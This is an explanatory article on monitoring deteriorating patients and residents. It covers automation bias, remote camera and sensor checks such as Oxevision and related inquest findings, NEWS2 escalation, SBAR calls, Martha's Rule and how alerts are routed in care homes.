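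These figures assume that staff do their rounds as often and as carefully as before, and that anyone who responds to a true alert recognises the danger. They also leave out how quickly help arrives, which is an advantage of alerts. With a round every two hours, a resident who falls waits an hour on average, whereas an alert may bring someone in minutes.

The weakest assumption is that rounds find 60% of events whether or not the system detects them. A resident who is slowly losing consciousness in bed may make no movement or sound for a sensor to pick up, and a worker who looks in with a torch may think she is asleep. Staff who act on every alert will still miss 3 of the 4 unflagged events if rounds find only one, and all 4 if rounds find none, as they would without rounds.

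Staff and sensors can also miss different events. A worker will easily see a resident lying in a corridor that has no sensor, and if rounds find all 4 unflagged events, staff miss nothing. A home can make this more likely by using rounds to check for signs its sensors cannot register, such as a grey face, a clammy hand or an untouched drink.

### Experiments with aids that miss events

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested in a laboratory whether people watch less closely when an automated aid is also monitoring. Eighty students worked on a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended an action. The researchers told this group that the aid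 could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave a wrong instruction for six other events, and students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%), even though the correct information was on the same screen.

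The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because they got more of the correctly prompted events right. The experiment therefore gives little reason to remove the aid. But it shows that a gain on prompted events can come with a loss on unprompted ones that is not visible in the total score. If the six silent events had been the most dangerous, the group with the better total could have done more harm. The aid also did not seem to free attention for other work, since the students who had it steered no better and found the task just as difficult.

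Excessive trust does not easily explain the misses. The students left much of the watching to the aid even though they underrated it, estimating on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Skitka's other explanations, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), were that people prefer whatever takes the least mental effort, that they work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task, and that they tend to treat a computer as an authority. A night worker could rely on corridor sensors in the same way, even while saying that they are unreliable.

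A second worker may not solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects the decisions of teams as well as individuals.

How consistently a system performs also seems to affect how well people notice what it misses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some people, and a share that switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at spotting the malfunctions it missed. When people had only the monitoring to do, they spotted these very efficiently,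 whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

When a bed sensor behaves the same way every night and staff are busy with medicines, laundry and call bells, their situation resembles the condition in which participants stopped checking. The comparison is limited because the participants worked in short sessions and nobody could come to harm.

It is less clear how far these results apply to experienced staff doing realistic work. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other indicators to check and later said the message alone was not enough. However, these pilots followed a false alert, which is different from missing an event that triggered no alert.

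The wider theory, known as the lumberjack model, predicts that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with expert operators in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not properly tested the prediction. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 attempt to repeat a related and well-known 1996 experiment on trust, which used a simulated pasteurising plant. The results were inconsistent with the original.

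The closest evidence from care comes from two studies. In one, an experiment, clinicians left more patients untreated when an AI withheld its prediction. In the other, surgical nurses said they noticed changes less once vital signs were always on view. Neither study counted the emergencies that ward staff missed because there had been no alert. The laboratory results are a good reason to expect such misses, but a care home cannot use them to estimate how many.

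### Fewer night checks in care homes

Acoustic monitoring sensors pick up sounds in a resident's room and alert staff to a disturbance. The Department of Health and Social Care says they are especially useful at night because they reduce the need for frequent, intrusive checks that might disturb residents' sleep.

The case for fewer checks is strong. If staff in the invented home looked in on all 40 residents five times a night, they would make 200 visits. The home averages fewer than one event a night, so nearly all the visits would find someone who was fine. At 90 seconds each, they would take five hours of staff time, which could go to someone who is awake and frightened. Some visits would wake a resident, who might then get up confused and fall. A care home is also where its residents live, and few adults would accept a stranger opening their bedroom door every two hours in their own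 home.

Acoustic monitoring systems pick up only dangers that make a noise, such as a thud, a shout or a long bout of coughing. A resident with diabetes whose blood sugar drops while she sleeps may make no sound, and neither may someone who has had a stroke or is lying in a wet bed. The department's guidance does not give a figure for how many emergencies these systems miss. For evidence of their benefits, it links to a case study on the website of WCS Care, a care provider that uses one.

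A home would therefore do better to decide about checks resident by resident. Fewer visits would suit someone who sleeps badly when disturbed, can call out and has no illness that might worsen unnoticed, but not someone who takes insulin, has recently hit her head or cannot call for help. The home could drop one round at a time, record every resident staff find in trouble and estimate how long she had been like that. If staff start finding more residents cold, wet or on the floor in the morning, the home has cut too many checks.

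### Cameras on mental health wards

Mental health wards in England have gone further with remote checks. Oxevision, made by Oxehealth, which now trades as LIO, puts an infrared-sensitive camera in a patient's bedroom. It measures pulse and breathing without contact, shows staff whether the patient is in the bedroom or bathroom, and alerts them to possible danger. *Is it safe?*, an investigation by the newsletter Democracy for Sale, found that the company had agreements with 25 mental health trusts, nearly half of those in England. Staff could view up to 15 seconds of video at a time.

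The company says Oxevision reduces falls and self-harm and helps staff respond to risks. Its founder, Lionel Tarassenko, told the newsletter there was no evidence that "appropriate use" of the technology had contributed to any inpatient's death. This leaves open whether having the camera makes inappropriate use more likely.

Patients on these wards are often at risk of harming themselves, so staff must check on them at set intervals, day and night. At Oxford Health, an NHS trust, the minimum is once an hour. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), the trust acknowledged in its first procedure for Oxevision that checks can disturb patients' sleep and damage their relationship with staff. With hourly checks, a patient asleep from ten until seven may have someone at the door nine times, so a camera that can confirm she is breathing is appealing.

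Trusts disagree about whether a camera check can count as a required observation. Oxford Health's patient leaflet, *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, says staff can either go to the bedroom or use the camera without going in. The North East London trust originally told staff to treat Oxevision as a "safety net" between the required observations. The East London trust uses it only in seclusion rooms and cites an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation".

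#### What the evaluations found

Much of the published evidence is weak. Two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, reviewed 45 papers for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex. A study led by Ndebele reported the most striking result they discussed, 44% less self-harm with Oxevision. Self-harm fell by 22% on the wards that installed it, a change that was not statistically significant. The 44% figure came from comparing those wards with others where self-harm had risen.

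The two percentages imply that self-harm rose by about 39% on the comparison wards. If both groups had started with 100 incidents, the Oxevision wards would have ended with 78 and the comparison wards with 139, and 78 is 44% less than 139. Comparing the groups this way is a legitimate method of allowing for changes that affect every ward. But the cause of the increase is unknown, and with so few wards, one or two new patients could have produced it. Donnelly pointed out that the 22% fall would have been more impressive if the same pattern had appeared across many wards.

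A larger analysis, led by Kekic, combined before-and-after data from six trusts on self-harm, falls, assaults, restraint and rapid tranquillisation. Its first version appeared in 2023, but the journal retracted it because authors who worked for Oxehealth had not declared this as a conflict of interest. Their affiliations named the company, but the reviewers could not see them. Kekic disputed the retraction. The extended version from 2026 reports a "promising association" with fewer incidents and recommends better-controlled studies.

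Such studies also have a problem with counting, because incident reports include only what staff notice and write down. If a camera leads staff to visit less often, they may record fewer incidents simply because they see fewer. The bias could also run the other way, since alerts may reveal incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Independent reviews have been more sceptical. NHS England commissioned a review, led by Griffiths, which found 32 studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards and judged them too different to combine. It found insufficient evidence that the technology improves safety or reduces costs. Nine of the studies concerned Oxevision, and according to Democracy for Sale, eight of the nine declared conflicts of interest connected to Oxehealth. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, commissioned a further review, *Exploring evidence regarding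 vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025). Christodoulou told the inquiry that this review also found limited evidence, some of low or moderate quality.

Donnelly and Christodoulou concluded that the evidence gives "low to moderate support" for the idea that such systems may improve some safety outcomes, with substantial uncertainty about the size and cause of any effect. According to Edwards's *Mental health services in Essex*, a commentary on the hearings, they also thought the system could probably save money by reducing one-to-one observation. This is when a member of staff stays with a patient, so the saving would come from replacing that person's presence with a camera.

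#### Official policy and criticism

That kind of saving is hard to reconcile with national policy. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published in February 2025, tells trusts not to use technology to reduce the time staff spend with patients or to make up for low staffing. Trusts must seek consent from patients who have the capacity to give it, and must not apply a technology to everyone on a ward. Before buying a system with little good evidence behind it, a trust should run a trial and an independent evaluation. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, criticised the principles as vague and said trusts were not obliged to follow them.

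The camera itself harms some patients. One woman told Democracy for Sale that it was the first thing she saw when she opened her eyes and that she was too scared to sleep properly. Others slept in the bathroom or corridor to get away from it, according to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*. These accounts weaken the argument that cameras protect sleep, at least for people who already fear being watched. NSUN also argues that patients who find the system reassuring often overestimate what it can do. A patient who believes someone is always watching may not press the call bell.

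Other organisations have taken up these concerns. In February 2025, the charity Rethink Mental Illness updated its *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) to call for a pause in the system's use. Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has opened an investigation into the company behind Oxevision.

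In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, made Oxevision one of three case studies in a report on nurses' work. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, argue that such tools should be judged on more than technical performance, because they also change what nurses do and who has power over them. They add that employers often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. The same problem applies to remote checks, because even if a camera measures breathing perfectly, staff may not know who should go into the room.

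The North East London trust reviewed its use of Oxevision in July 2025 and found too little evidence of benefit, doubts about consent, and concerns about safety and personal care. It has since stopped using the system on most wards but keeps it in seclusion rooms and in rooms for people detained by the police. Oxford Health, by contrast, was due to have Oxevision on 25 of its 26 mental health wards by June 2026. It asks patients for consent before switching a camera on.

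### Deaths where staff relied on the camera

Morgan-Rose Hart was 18 when she died in July 2022, after harming herself on a ward in Harlow, Essex. According to the coroner's report, *Morgan-Rose Hart* (Hayes, 2023), staff last saw her in person at 14:06 on the day she harmed herself. They were supposed to check on her every hour, and someone falsified the later entries in her observation record. The ward's monitoring system, Oxevision, gave an alert if a patient spent more than three minutes in the bathroom, and staff then had to check on her in person. At 15:31 someone reset the alert for Hart's bathroom. Staff later tried several times to read her vital signs remotely, but could not because she was still in the bathroom. Nobody checked on her in person until 16:20, when staff found her unresponsive.

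The system had correctly raised an alert, but someone reset it without visiting Hart, so every colleague who looked at the display afterwards saw no alert when there should have been one. The display still showed an amber tile, which meant Hart was in the bathroom, and each failed attempt to get a reading was a reason to go to her room.

The jury found that neglect had contributed to her death and that staff on the ward were carrying out observations mainly through Oxevision. This breached the trust's policy, and most of the staff had no training in the system, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Morgan-Rose Hart*. Hayes remained concerned that some staff might be using the camera instead of face-to-face checks. The trust could not establish who had reset the alert, partly because staff borrowed each other's security passes.

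The three-minute rule may have made such resets more likely. If 15 patients each spend longer than that in the bathroom four times a day, staff must make 60 extra visits a day, nearly all to someone having a shower. Staff who cannot realistically follow a rule learn to clear alerts without checking, though this does not excuse the failure to check on Hart, who was at high risk of harming herself.

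Democracy for Sale reports two other cases. Michael Nolan, 63, died at Basildon hospital in Essex two days before Hart. His inquest heard that staff had used Oxevision as a substitute for physical observations, and the jury found that their training in it was inadequate. A patient at St Charles hospital in London died in March 2023. In a report on the trust that runs the hospital, CQC inspectors wrote that staff had relied on Oxevision, "which at the time was switched off". The trust dismissed three people and said it had never intended technology to replace care from staff.

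BBC News' *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust* reports that the Essex trust responsible for Hart and Nolan has told the Lampard Inquiry it has made "very substantial changes" to how it uses Oxevision. The trust has also accepted that staff may have misused the system, according to BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*.

These deaths show that staff sometimes use a camera in place of a visit, even where policy forbids it. But we cannot tell from them whether Oxevision makes wards more or less dangerous, because nobody knows how many deaths would have happened without it. Staff can also miss checks on ordinary rounds. Camden New Journal's *‘Missed opportunities' to prevent death of patient at Highgate Mental Centre* describes an inquest into the death of a man whom staff were supposed to check every hour. They missed several checks on the morning he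 died, when the ward had two support workers instead of three. A nurse told the coroner that worry about staffing had led them to rush.

### What staff learn from a visit

Routine measurements also give nurses a reason to enter a patient's room. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* (Gardenier, Cramer and van Est, 2025) reports interviews with 11 nurses on a heart and lung surgery ward in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. The hospital was testing a camera that reads heart rate from tiny colour changes in the face and breathing from chest movements. Nurses took each patient's vital signs by hand three times a day, and the camera could make those visits unnecessary.

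Most of the nurses liked the idea of earlier warnings. Three sets of readings a day leave gaps of several hours, during which a patient can become seriously ill. But the nurses said they also used the visits to see how a patient looked, moved and talked. One explained that patients with a negative attitude recover more slowly and that "you will only notice that if you talk to someone".

Some nurses expected little to change, because they would still go in to dress wounds or answer requests. Many feared that staff would skip patients who needed no particular care and did not ask for help. This is plausible, because a quiet patient with a dry wound and normal readings gives nobody a reason to visit, so she would lose the most contact. The nurses were predicting the effects of a camera still in development, and the study did not measure how often they visited before and after.

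CONCERN and the worry scores that Romero-Brufau and colleagues collected both provide measured evidence that what nurses notice during visits can predict deterioration. Worry scores are especially useful for patients the system has not flagged, because the nurse has to form a view of every patient.

Nurses' worry also produces false alarms. In Romero-Brufau's study there was only about one serious event for every 184 patient-shifts, so even a nurse with excellent judgement will mostly worry about people who stay well. To find out what a nurse's worry adds to the system's data, researchers would need to look only at patients with no alert and compare those whose nurse was worried with those whose nurse was not. A nurse has to see a patient to make either judgement, so a service that cuts visits because its monitor is reliable also weakens the best check on what the monitor misses.

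### When silence means that the sensor has failed

A monitor that raises no alert may be working properly, missing an event or not working at all, and these can look the same from the office. North East London's safety assessment of Oxevision listed tampering with sensors and displays of wrong data among the risks. At a trust that asks for consent, a camera may also be off because the patient refused, even if the one next door is on. The Eindhoven camera has a shutter that a nurse or patient can close for privacy, and someone has to remember to open it again. A display should therefore show "off" and "no reading" differently from "no concerns".

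Staff should suspect a failed or blind sensor when:

- the latest reading is old, or has stayed exactly the same for hours
- the display shows no reading although the person is in the room
- the display places the person somewhere other than where staff have just seen her
- someone who usually triggers alerts has stopped doing so, and nothing about her has changed
- several rooms go quiet at once, which points to a power or network fault
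- the log shows that someone cleared an alert, but nobody recorded a visit

An absence of alerts is stronger evidence of a fault when it covers the whole building than when it covers one person. In the invented care home, there was an alert on about 11% of resident-nights. A resident with that rate would have a 43% chance of going a week without one, so staff can't infer much about her sensor from a quiet week. If alerts were spread evenly, a night with no alerts from any of the 40 residents would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. In a real home, a few residents usually cause most of the alerts, so a silent night is less unusual, particularly if one of them is in hospital, but it is still a good reason to test the system.

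The simplest test is to set off an alert at the start of each shift, for example by pressing and releasing a bed mat, and check that the message reaches the right phone. This takes a minute or two. Testing a different room each night would cover the home in 40 nights. If the message does not arrive, staff should go back to full rounds until someone repairs the system, and tell the next shift why.

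## Escalating a concern, with or without an alert

A nurse or care worker who finds someone getting worse often cannot treat them alone. An escalation procedure sets out when to call for help, whom to call, what to tell them, how quickly they must come and what to do if they don't.

### The NEWS2 procedure

NEWS2 comes with such a procedure. The table combines the responses in the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), the risk levels in its *Chart 2* (2017), and the time limits that the college added in *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020). These limits apply when the score is new for the patient.

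| NEWS2 score | Risk | Take readings at least | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 for any single measurement | Low to medium | Every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, who review the patient and decide whether to escalate |
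| 5–6 | Medium | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team immediately and requests an urgent assessment, which should happen within 60 minutes |
| 7 or more | High | Continuously (the 2020 guidance has every 30 minutes at first) | The nurse immediately informs a doctor of at least specialist registrar level. A team with critical care skills assesses the patient within 30 minutes and considers a move to intensive or high-dependency care |

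If a patient scoring 7 or more does not improve, a senior clinician should see them within 60 minutes. Some people with chronic illness score highly every day, so a clinician who has assessed such a patient can set a different threshold for them.

When a patient's total score is 1–4, the nurse decides whether to escalate. In an invented example, a 71-year-old man had bowel surgery two days ago. At two in the afternoon his breathing rate is 20, his oxygen saturation is 95% on room air, his systolic blood pressure is 118, his pulse is 94 and his temperature is 37.6 °C. He is fully alert. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017) gives him 1 point for oxygen saturation, 1 for his pulse and none for anything else. With a total of 2, he might not have another set of readings until eight in the evening.

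His nurse is worried all the same. His hands are cold, he has left his lunch, and he tells her he feels worse than he did this morning. His systolic pressure has fallen by 47 from its usual level of about 165, but his total has not changed because any value from 111 to 219 scores 0. He also takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and can hide the fast pulse that internal bleeding often causes.

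Small differences in measurement can also change the score. A breathing rate of 20 scores 0, but 21 scores 2. If the nurse counted 10 breaths in half a minute and doubled it, one more breath would have taken the patient's total score from 2 to 4.

The Royal College of Physicians advises that any concern about a patient's condition should prompt an urgent clinical review, whatever the patient's score.

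### Making the call

Many hospitals teach staff to organise such a call under four headings, known as SBAR: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. This nurse might say:

- **Situation:** "I'm calling about Mr Shah in bed 12. His NEWS2 is only 2, but I'm worried about him."
- **Background:** "He had a bowel resection two days ago. He's on a beta-blocker, and his systolic is normally about 165."
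- **Assessment:** "It's 118 now. His hands are cold and he says he feels worse. I think he could be bleeding."
- **Recommendation:** "Please come and see him in the next half hour. I'll repeat his readings in 15 minutes. Is there anything you want me to do before then?"

The assessment matters most here, because a busy doctor who hears only "he's scoring 2" will probably see him last. It also matters with high scores. A nurse who reports only "he's scoring 5" has passed on the software's output, and the doctor can't tell whether she has examined the patient. To say what she thinks is wrong with him, she has to form a view. She may be mistaken about the bleeding, but the doctor can then correct her.

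The call should end with a time by which the doctor will come. The Royal College of Physicians recommends that every hospital have a process to ensure a response day and night, but leaves each hospital to decide who gets the next call. A usable policy names that person in advance. For example, if the ward doctor has not come by 2.40, the nurse rings the registrar, and if the registrar is in theatre, she rings the critical care outreach team (specialist staff who see deteriorating patients on the wards). She should call the next person sooner if the patient gets worse.

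The college also asks staff to record when they escalated, when someone responded and how senior that person was. A note that reads "doctor informed" would not show whether the doctor came in ten minutes or three hours.

### When habit helps and when it replaces thought

Nursing staff do many of these things without much deliberation. Smith, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Automaticity and habit in recognition and responses to clinical deterioration*, surveyed 220 registered nurses, enrolled nurses and healthcare assistants at two hospitals in the UK, one in Singapore and one in Finland, all of which use NEWS2. Staff reported which of 22 actions they carried out and, for each of those, rated their agreement with four statements, such as that they did it "without thinking". The average rating for an action could range from 1 (did not feel automatic at all) to 5 (felt completely automatic).

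| Action | Staff who do it | Average automaticity |
|---|---|---|
| Assess how conscious the patient is | 95% | 4.04 |
| Enter vital signs in the record | 91% | 4.03 |
| Repeat abnormal vital signs | 85% | 3.92 |
| Telephone the outreach or emergency team | 75% | 3.77 |
| Measure breathing rate | 86% | 3.73 |
| Plan what to say before escalating | 75% | 3.72 |
| Ask the family how the patient seems | 63% | 3.54 |
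| Talk to the family about the deterioration | 62% | 3.54 |

The averages are all within half a point of each other, and individual answers varied much more than that, so the ranking means little. The percentages are more informative. A quarter of staff did not plan what to say before escalating, and more than a third did not ask the family how the patient seemed, although relatives may notice a change before it affects any measurement. In Finland, 94% telephoned the outreach or emergency team themselves, compared with 71% in the UK and 62% in Singapore, a difference that may reflect local rules about who makes the call.

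Staff who had been in their job longer did not report more automatic behaviour. The researchers point out that habits form when people repeat a particular action in response to a particular cue, and two nurses who each have ten years' experience may have seen very different numbers of deteriorating patients.

These are volunteers' descriptions of themselves, and people may misjudge how much they think. The survey also did not measure whether the staff whose actions were most automatic escalated the right patients.

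Habit is most useful when the signs are obvious. A nurse who sees a score of 8 and immediately calls for help saves time, and if she is wrong, the team that arrives will find out. At a score of 2, the habit is to write it down and move on. Nobody comes to check that decision, so a mistake may last until the next readings. Smith and colleagues suggest an "if-then" plan in which the nurse does a fuller assessment if the score is low but the patient feels worse than before. The plan aims to make stopping to think a habit, but they did not test whether it works.

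A hospital cannot tell from an audit of NEWS2 compliance whether its nurses call for help because of the score or because of their own judgement. At a score of 5, a nurse who called because the chart required it would pass the audit, and so would one who called because she had examined the patient and was alarmed.

### Digital scores and the next set of readings

If delays happened mainly because staff miscalculated scores or forgot the rules, software that helped with both should shorten the delays. Wong, Bonnici and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol*, tested this at four Oxford hospitals in 2015 and 2016. Wards moved from paper charts to a tablet computer in stages (a stepped-wedge design), as wards in the SCREEN trial did with sepsis alerts. Nurses typed in the readings, and the tablet calculated the score and showed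 the relevant part of the escalation procedure.

The hospitals used their own score, not NEWS2. At 3 points or more, staff had to take another set of readings within an hour and call a senior doctor. The analysis covers 12,802 admissions in which a patient reached 3 points within 48 hours of arriving on the ward. Staff recorded readings on paper in 1,084 of these admissions and on the tablet in 11,718. The median time to the next readings was 128 minutes with paper and 131 minutes with the tablet. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.07), so the tablet made little or no difference to how soon nurses took the next readings. About three-quarters of patients in each group waited longer than 73 minutes.

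The hospitals chose the order in which wards switched rather than randomising it, and the paper group had far fewer patients. Even so, the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a large improvement. Staff also rated the tablet as easy to use, so a clumsy design is unlikely to explain the result.

It is harder to say why so many readings were late. There may have been too few nurses to take them on time, which a tablet would not change. Nurses may also have judged that many of these patients did not need hourly readings, since a pulse of 113 and a temperature of 37.5 °C were enough to reach 3 points. Some probably looked in on the patient without recording anything. The time to the next recorded set doesn't show whether a patient was neglected or a nurse had checked him and was satisfied.

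### Routes that do not need a score

The Oxford procedure also let a nurse record on the chart that she was concerned, which required hourly readings and a call to a doctor even if the score was 0. This rule is sensible given the evidence, described earlier, that nurses' worry predicts deterioration. It also spares a junior nurse from having to justify a call about a patient with a low score, because she is following the procedure.

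This still leaves her dependent on the patient's own team. Martha's Rule, introduced in England after 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, gives her another route. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) lists three parts:

- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answer.
- Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.
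- Patients, families and carers can ask for the same review, and the hospital advertises how to do it.

People made more than 19,000 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The July total of 1,678 was the highest for any month. Calls have grown partly because more hospitals are taking part, with 221 sites in March 2026 compared with 147 at the start. The government extended the rule to maternity care in June 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026), and emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028.

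Detailed outcomes run to March 2026, by which time there had been 13,481 calls. Families and carers made 72% of them.

| Caller | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer or specialist referral, such as a move to intensive care, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. The remaining 1,832 led to documented advice with no change. In 57 cases the outcome was end-of-life care.

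From June 2025, hospitals also reported whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review anyway. Of 2,255 deterioration calls with a score recorded beforehand, 1,816 (81%) were for patients whose score would not have triggered one. In 1,248 of these cases, the patient was transferred or had a change in treatment. Staff relying on the score alone might have taken these steps later or not at all.

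When an early warning score is high, the ward usually calls a doctor and the family has less reason to ring, so patients with low scores are bound to be over-represented among the calls. The 81% figure therefore does not mean that the scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients. The other 439 calls are troubling because those patients' scores should already have brought someone to the bedside, yet somebody still felt the need to call. Perhaps nobody had come, or perhaps a doctor had come and the family was not reassured, but the figures do not show which.

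### Do these routes add unnecessary calls?

A reasonable objection is that a telephone line open to anyone will take skilled staff away from patients who need them more. Two-thirds of the calls were not about acute deterioration, and it seems perverse to add another source of false alarms when the hospital's nurses already get too many.

But even in July, the record month, the roughly 220 sites averaged fewer than eight Martha's Rule calls each, or about one every four days. A single bedside monitor can produce more alarms than that in an hour. England has around 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, so there was roughly one call for every 900 admissions.

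Many of the calls that were not about deterioration were still about problems a hospital should fix. They included 3,360 failures of communication and 3,340 clinical concerns, including 494 problems with medicines and 392 delayed investigations. Only 2,445 calls, 18% of the total, were non-clinical, needed another service or fell under "other". About 19% of all calls led to a transfer, a specialist referral or a change in treatment for a deteriorating patient. That compares well with the sepsis alerts described earlier, of which often fewer than 15% were true, although the first figure counts calls that led to action and the second counts correct predictions.

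This answers the objection at the current volume of calls, but it doesn't show what would happen if ten times as many people rang. Seven trusts that piloted the rule in emergency departments needed no extra clinical staff, according to Healthcare Today, but they had only 69 calls between them in about half a year. The figures also don't include the time each review took, or a comparison group to show how many patients would have had the same treatment without the call. NHS England publishes them as management information and urges caution when interpreting them.

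Staff may be using the line too little. They are right about deterioration twice as often as families, but they made only 14% of the calls, an average of 167 a month nationally in the first three months of 2026. Many will have got help through the ordinary route and not needed the line. Others may have kept quiet for fear of offending a colleague, much as nurses who feel unable to question an alert may ignore it.

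### Care homes and home care

In a care home, the person who notices a change may be a care worker with no nurse on duty, who may have to wait in a telephone queue to speak to a doctor. The Royal College of Physicians has not set NEWS2 thresholds for action outside hospital because the research does not exist, though it thinks the score may help a clinician judge how urgent a case is. A home that treats a score of 5 as urgent because a ward chart does is therefore guessing, particularly for residents whose normal readings would already score points.

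Several of the college's instructions do suit a care home:

- If staff lack the equipment for one measurement, they should still add up the rest, record the score as incomplete and be readier to act on a low total.
- If they have the equipment but can't get a reading, they should treat this as a reason for an immediate response. An oxygen sensor that finds no signal on a cold finger may have a flat battery, but the resident may also have very poor circulation.
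- If nobody knows whether a resident's confusion is new, they should assume that it is. A relative can often settle the matter by answering whether she is more confused than usual.

Soft-sign tools start earlier, with changes that people can notice without equipment. Stop and Watch, which comes from American nursing homes, is a one-page list of signs whose first letters spell its name. The signs include "seems different than usual", "talks or communicates less", pain, eating and drinking less, agitation, tiredness and needing more help to walk. Anyone who sees a change, including a cleaner or a visiting daughter, can circle it and hand the page to a nurse.

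RESTORE2, designed for English care homes, sets out what staff do after noticing such signs. A worker who notices that a resident is "not herself" takes a set of measurements, calculates NEWS2, compares the result with what is normal for that resident, and follows an escalation pathway using an SBAR-style message. A shorter version, RESTORE2 mini, leaves out the measurements for homes that cannot take them.

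Soft signs are common, so these tools also produce false alarms. If each of twelve signs appeared by chance on 2% of days, independently of the others, about a fifth of residents would show at least one on any given day, which is eight or nine people in a home of 40. Signs tend to occur together, so fewer residents would be affected, but someone still has to decide which of them need a call. A worker who has known a resident for two years can do this far better than an agency worker on her first night. The list helps the agency worker mainly by giving her questions to ask.

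#### How a home sensor alert becomes a visit

A sensor in a person's home may detect a change when nobody else is there. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes a service in Medway, Kent, run by Kyndi, a council-owned technology company. Staff assess the person and explain what the equipment records. They then install smart bulbs, made by the start-up Circadacare, which contain sensors for sound, movement, light, temperature and humidity. Software learns what is normal in that home. A chronic cough raises no alert, but a cough that becomes more frequent at night does. Urgent alerts go out at once, and slower changes appear in a summary the next morning, so that carers know what to look for before they arrive.

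One woman began making sounds of distress late at night. The system sent an alert, and a carer found her leaning out of bed to reach a television remote she had dropped. The carer helped her, and she was unharmed. She might well have fallen without the alert, though nobody can know for certain.

This account comes from the council, the company and the supplier themselves, and it includes no figures for outcomes. They chose to accept more false alerts so that they would miss fewer events, and worked with care teams on how many alerts were tolerable and at what times of day. The most useful figure for another council would be the number of visits where the carer found nothing wrong. It would also need to know how long the carer took to arrive, because an alert about someone leaning out of bed is of little use to a carer 40 minutes away.

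#### Who receives the alert and who may close it

Each alert should go to one named person, and then automatically to a second if the first has not accepted it within a few minutes. If it goes to everyone at once, each worker may assume that another has responded. In home care the first recipient is often a call handler, who can speak to the person through a telephone or loudspeaker and send a responder if there is no answer. Families can receive alerts as well, but a relative should not be the only recipient, because they may be asleep with their phone on silent.

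Accepting an alert should be a separate step from closing it. The worker who accepts it is telling colleagues that she is on her way, and the alert should stay visible to them until someone has seen the resident. Morgan-Rose Hart's death shows the danger of letting staff clear an alert from a screen. In a care home, only someone who has been to the room should close the alert, under her own login and with a note of what she found. A call handler could close one after a proper conversation with the person at home, but should never do so because nobody answered.

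Concerns without an alert should go on the same list as alerts. Alerts stay open until someone deals with them, but a care worker's remark that "she's not right tonight" is lost at the end of the shift unless it is on the list too.

#### A lone worker at night

A care worker alone on a floor at 3 a.m. may find a resident hot, drowsy and breathing fast. If the resident is hard to wake, struggling to breathe or otherwise in immediate danger, the worker should ring 999 from the room, with the phone on loudspeaker to keep both hands free. The worker should not need a manager's permission, and the employer should say so in writing.

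If the danger is less immediate, she rings the home's on-call nurse or manager, or NHS 111, the health service's urgent advice line. She gives the same four-part message as a hospital nurse, with any readings she has and what the resident is normally like. She asks when someone will ring back and writes the time down. If nobody does, she calls again or tries the next number on the list. If the resident gets worse, she rings 999. The resident's care plan should be within reach, because some residents have decided against going to hospital and need a palliative care nurse instead.

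A second alert may arrive while the worker is in the room. She can't answer both, whatever the procedure, so the home should have someone who can come in at night. The worker should call that person as soon as one resident needs her to stay. If this happens every week, the home needs a second worker on the floor.

A home-care worker who has a concern should report it by phone before she leaves, even if she is due at her next visit in 20 minutes. Her office should rearrange that visit if the person she is with cannot safely be left alone.

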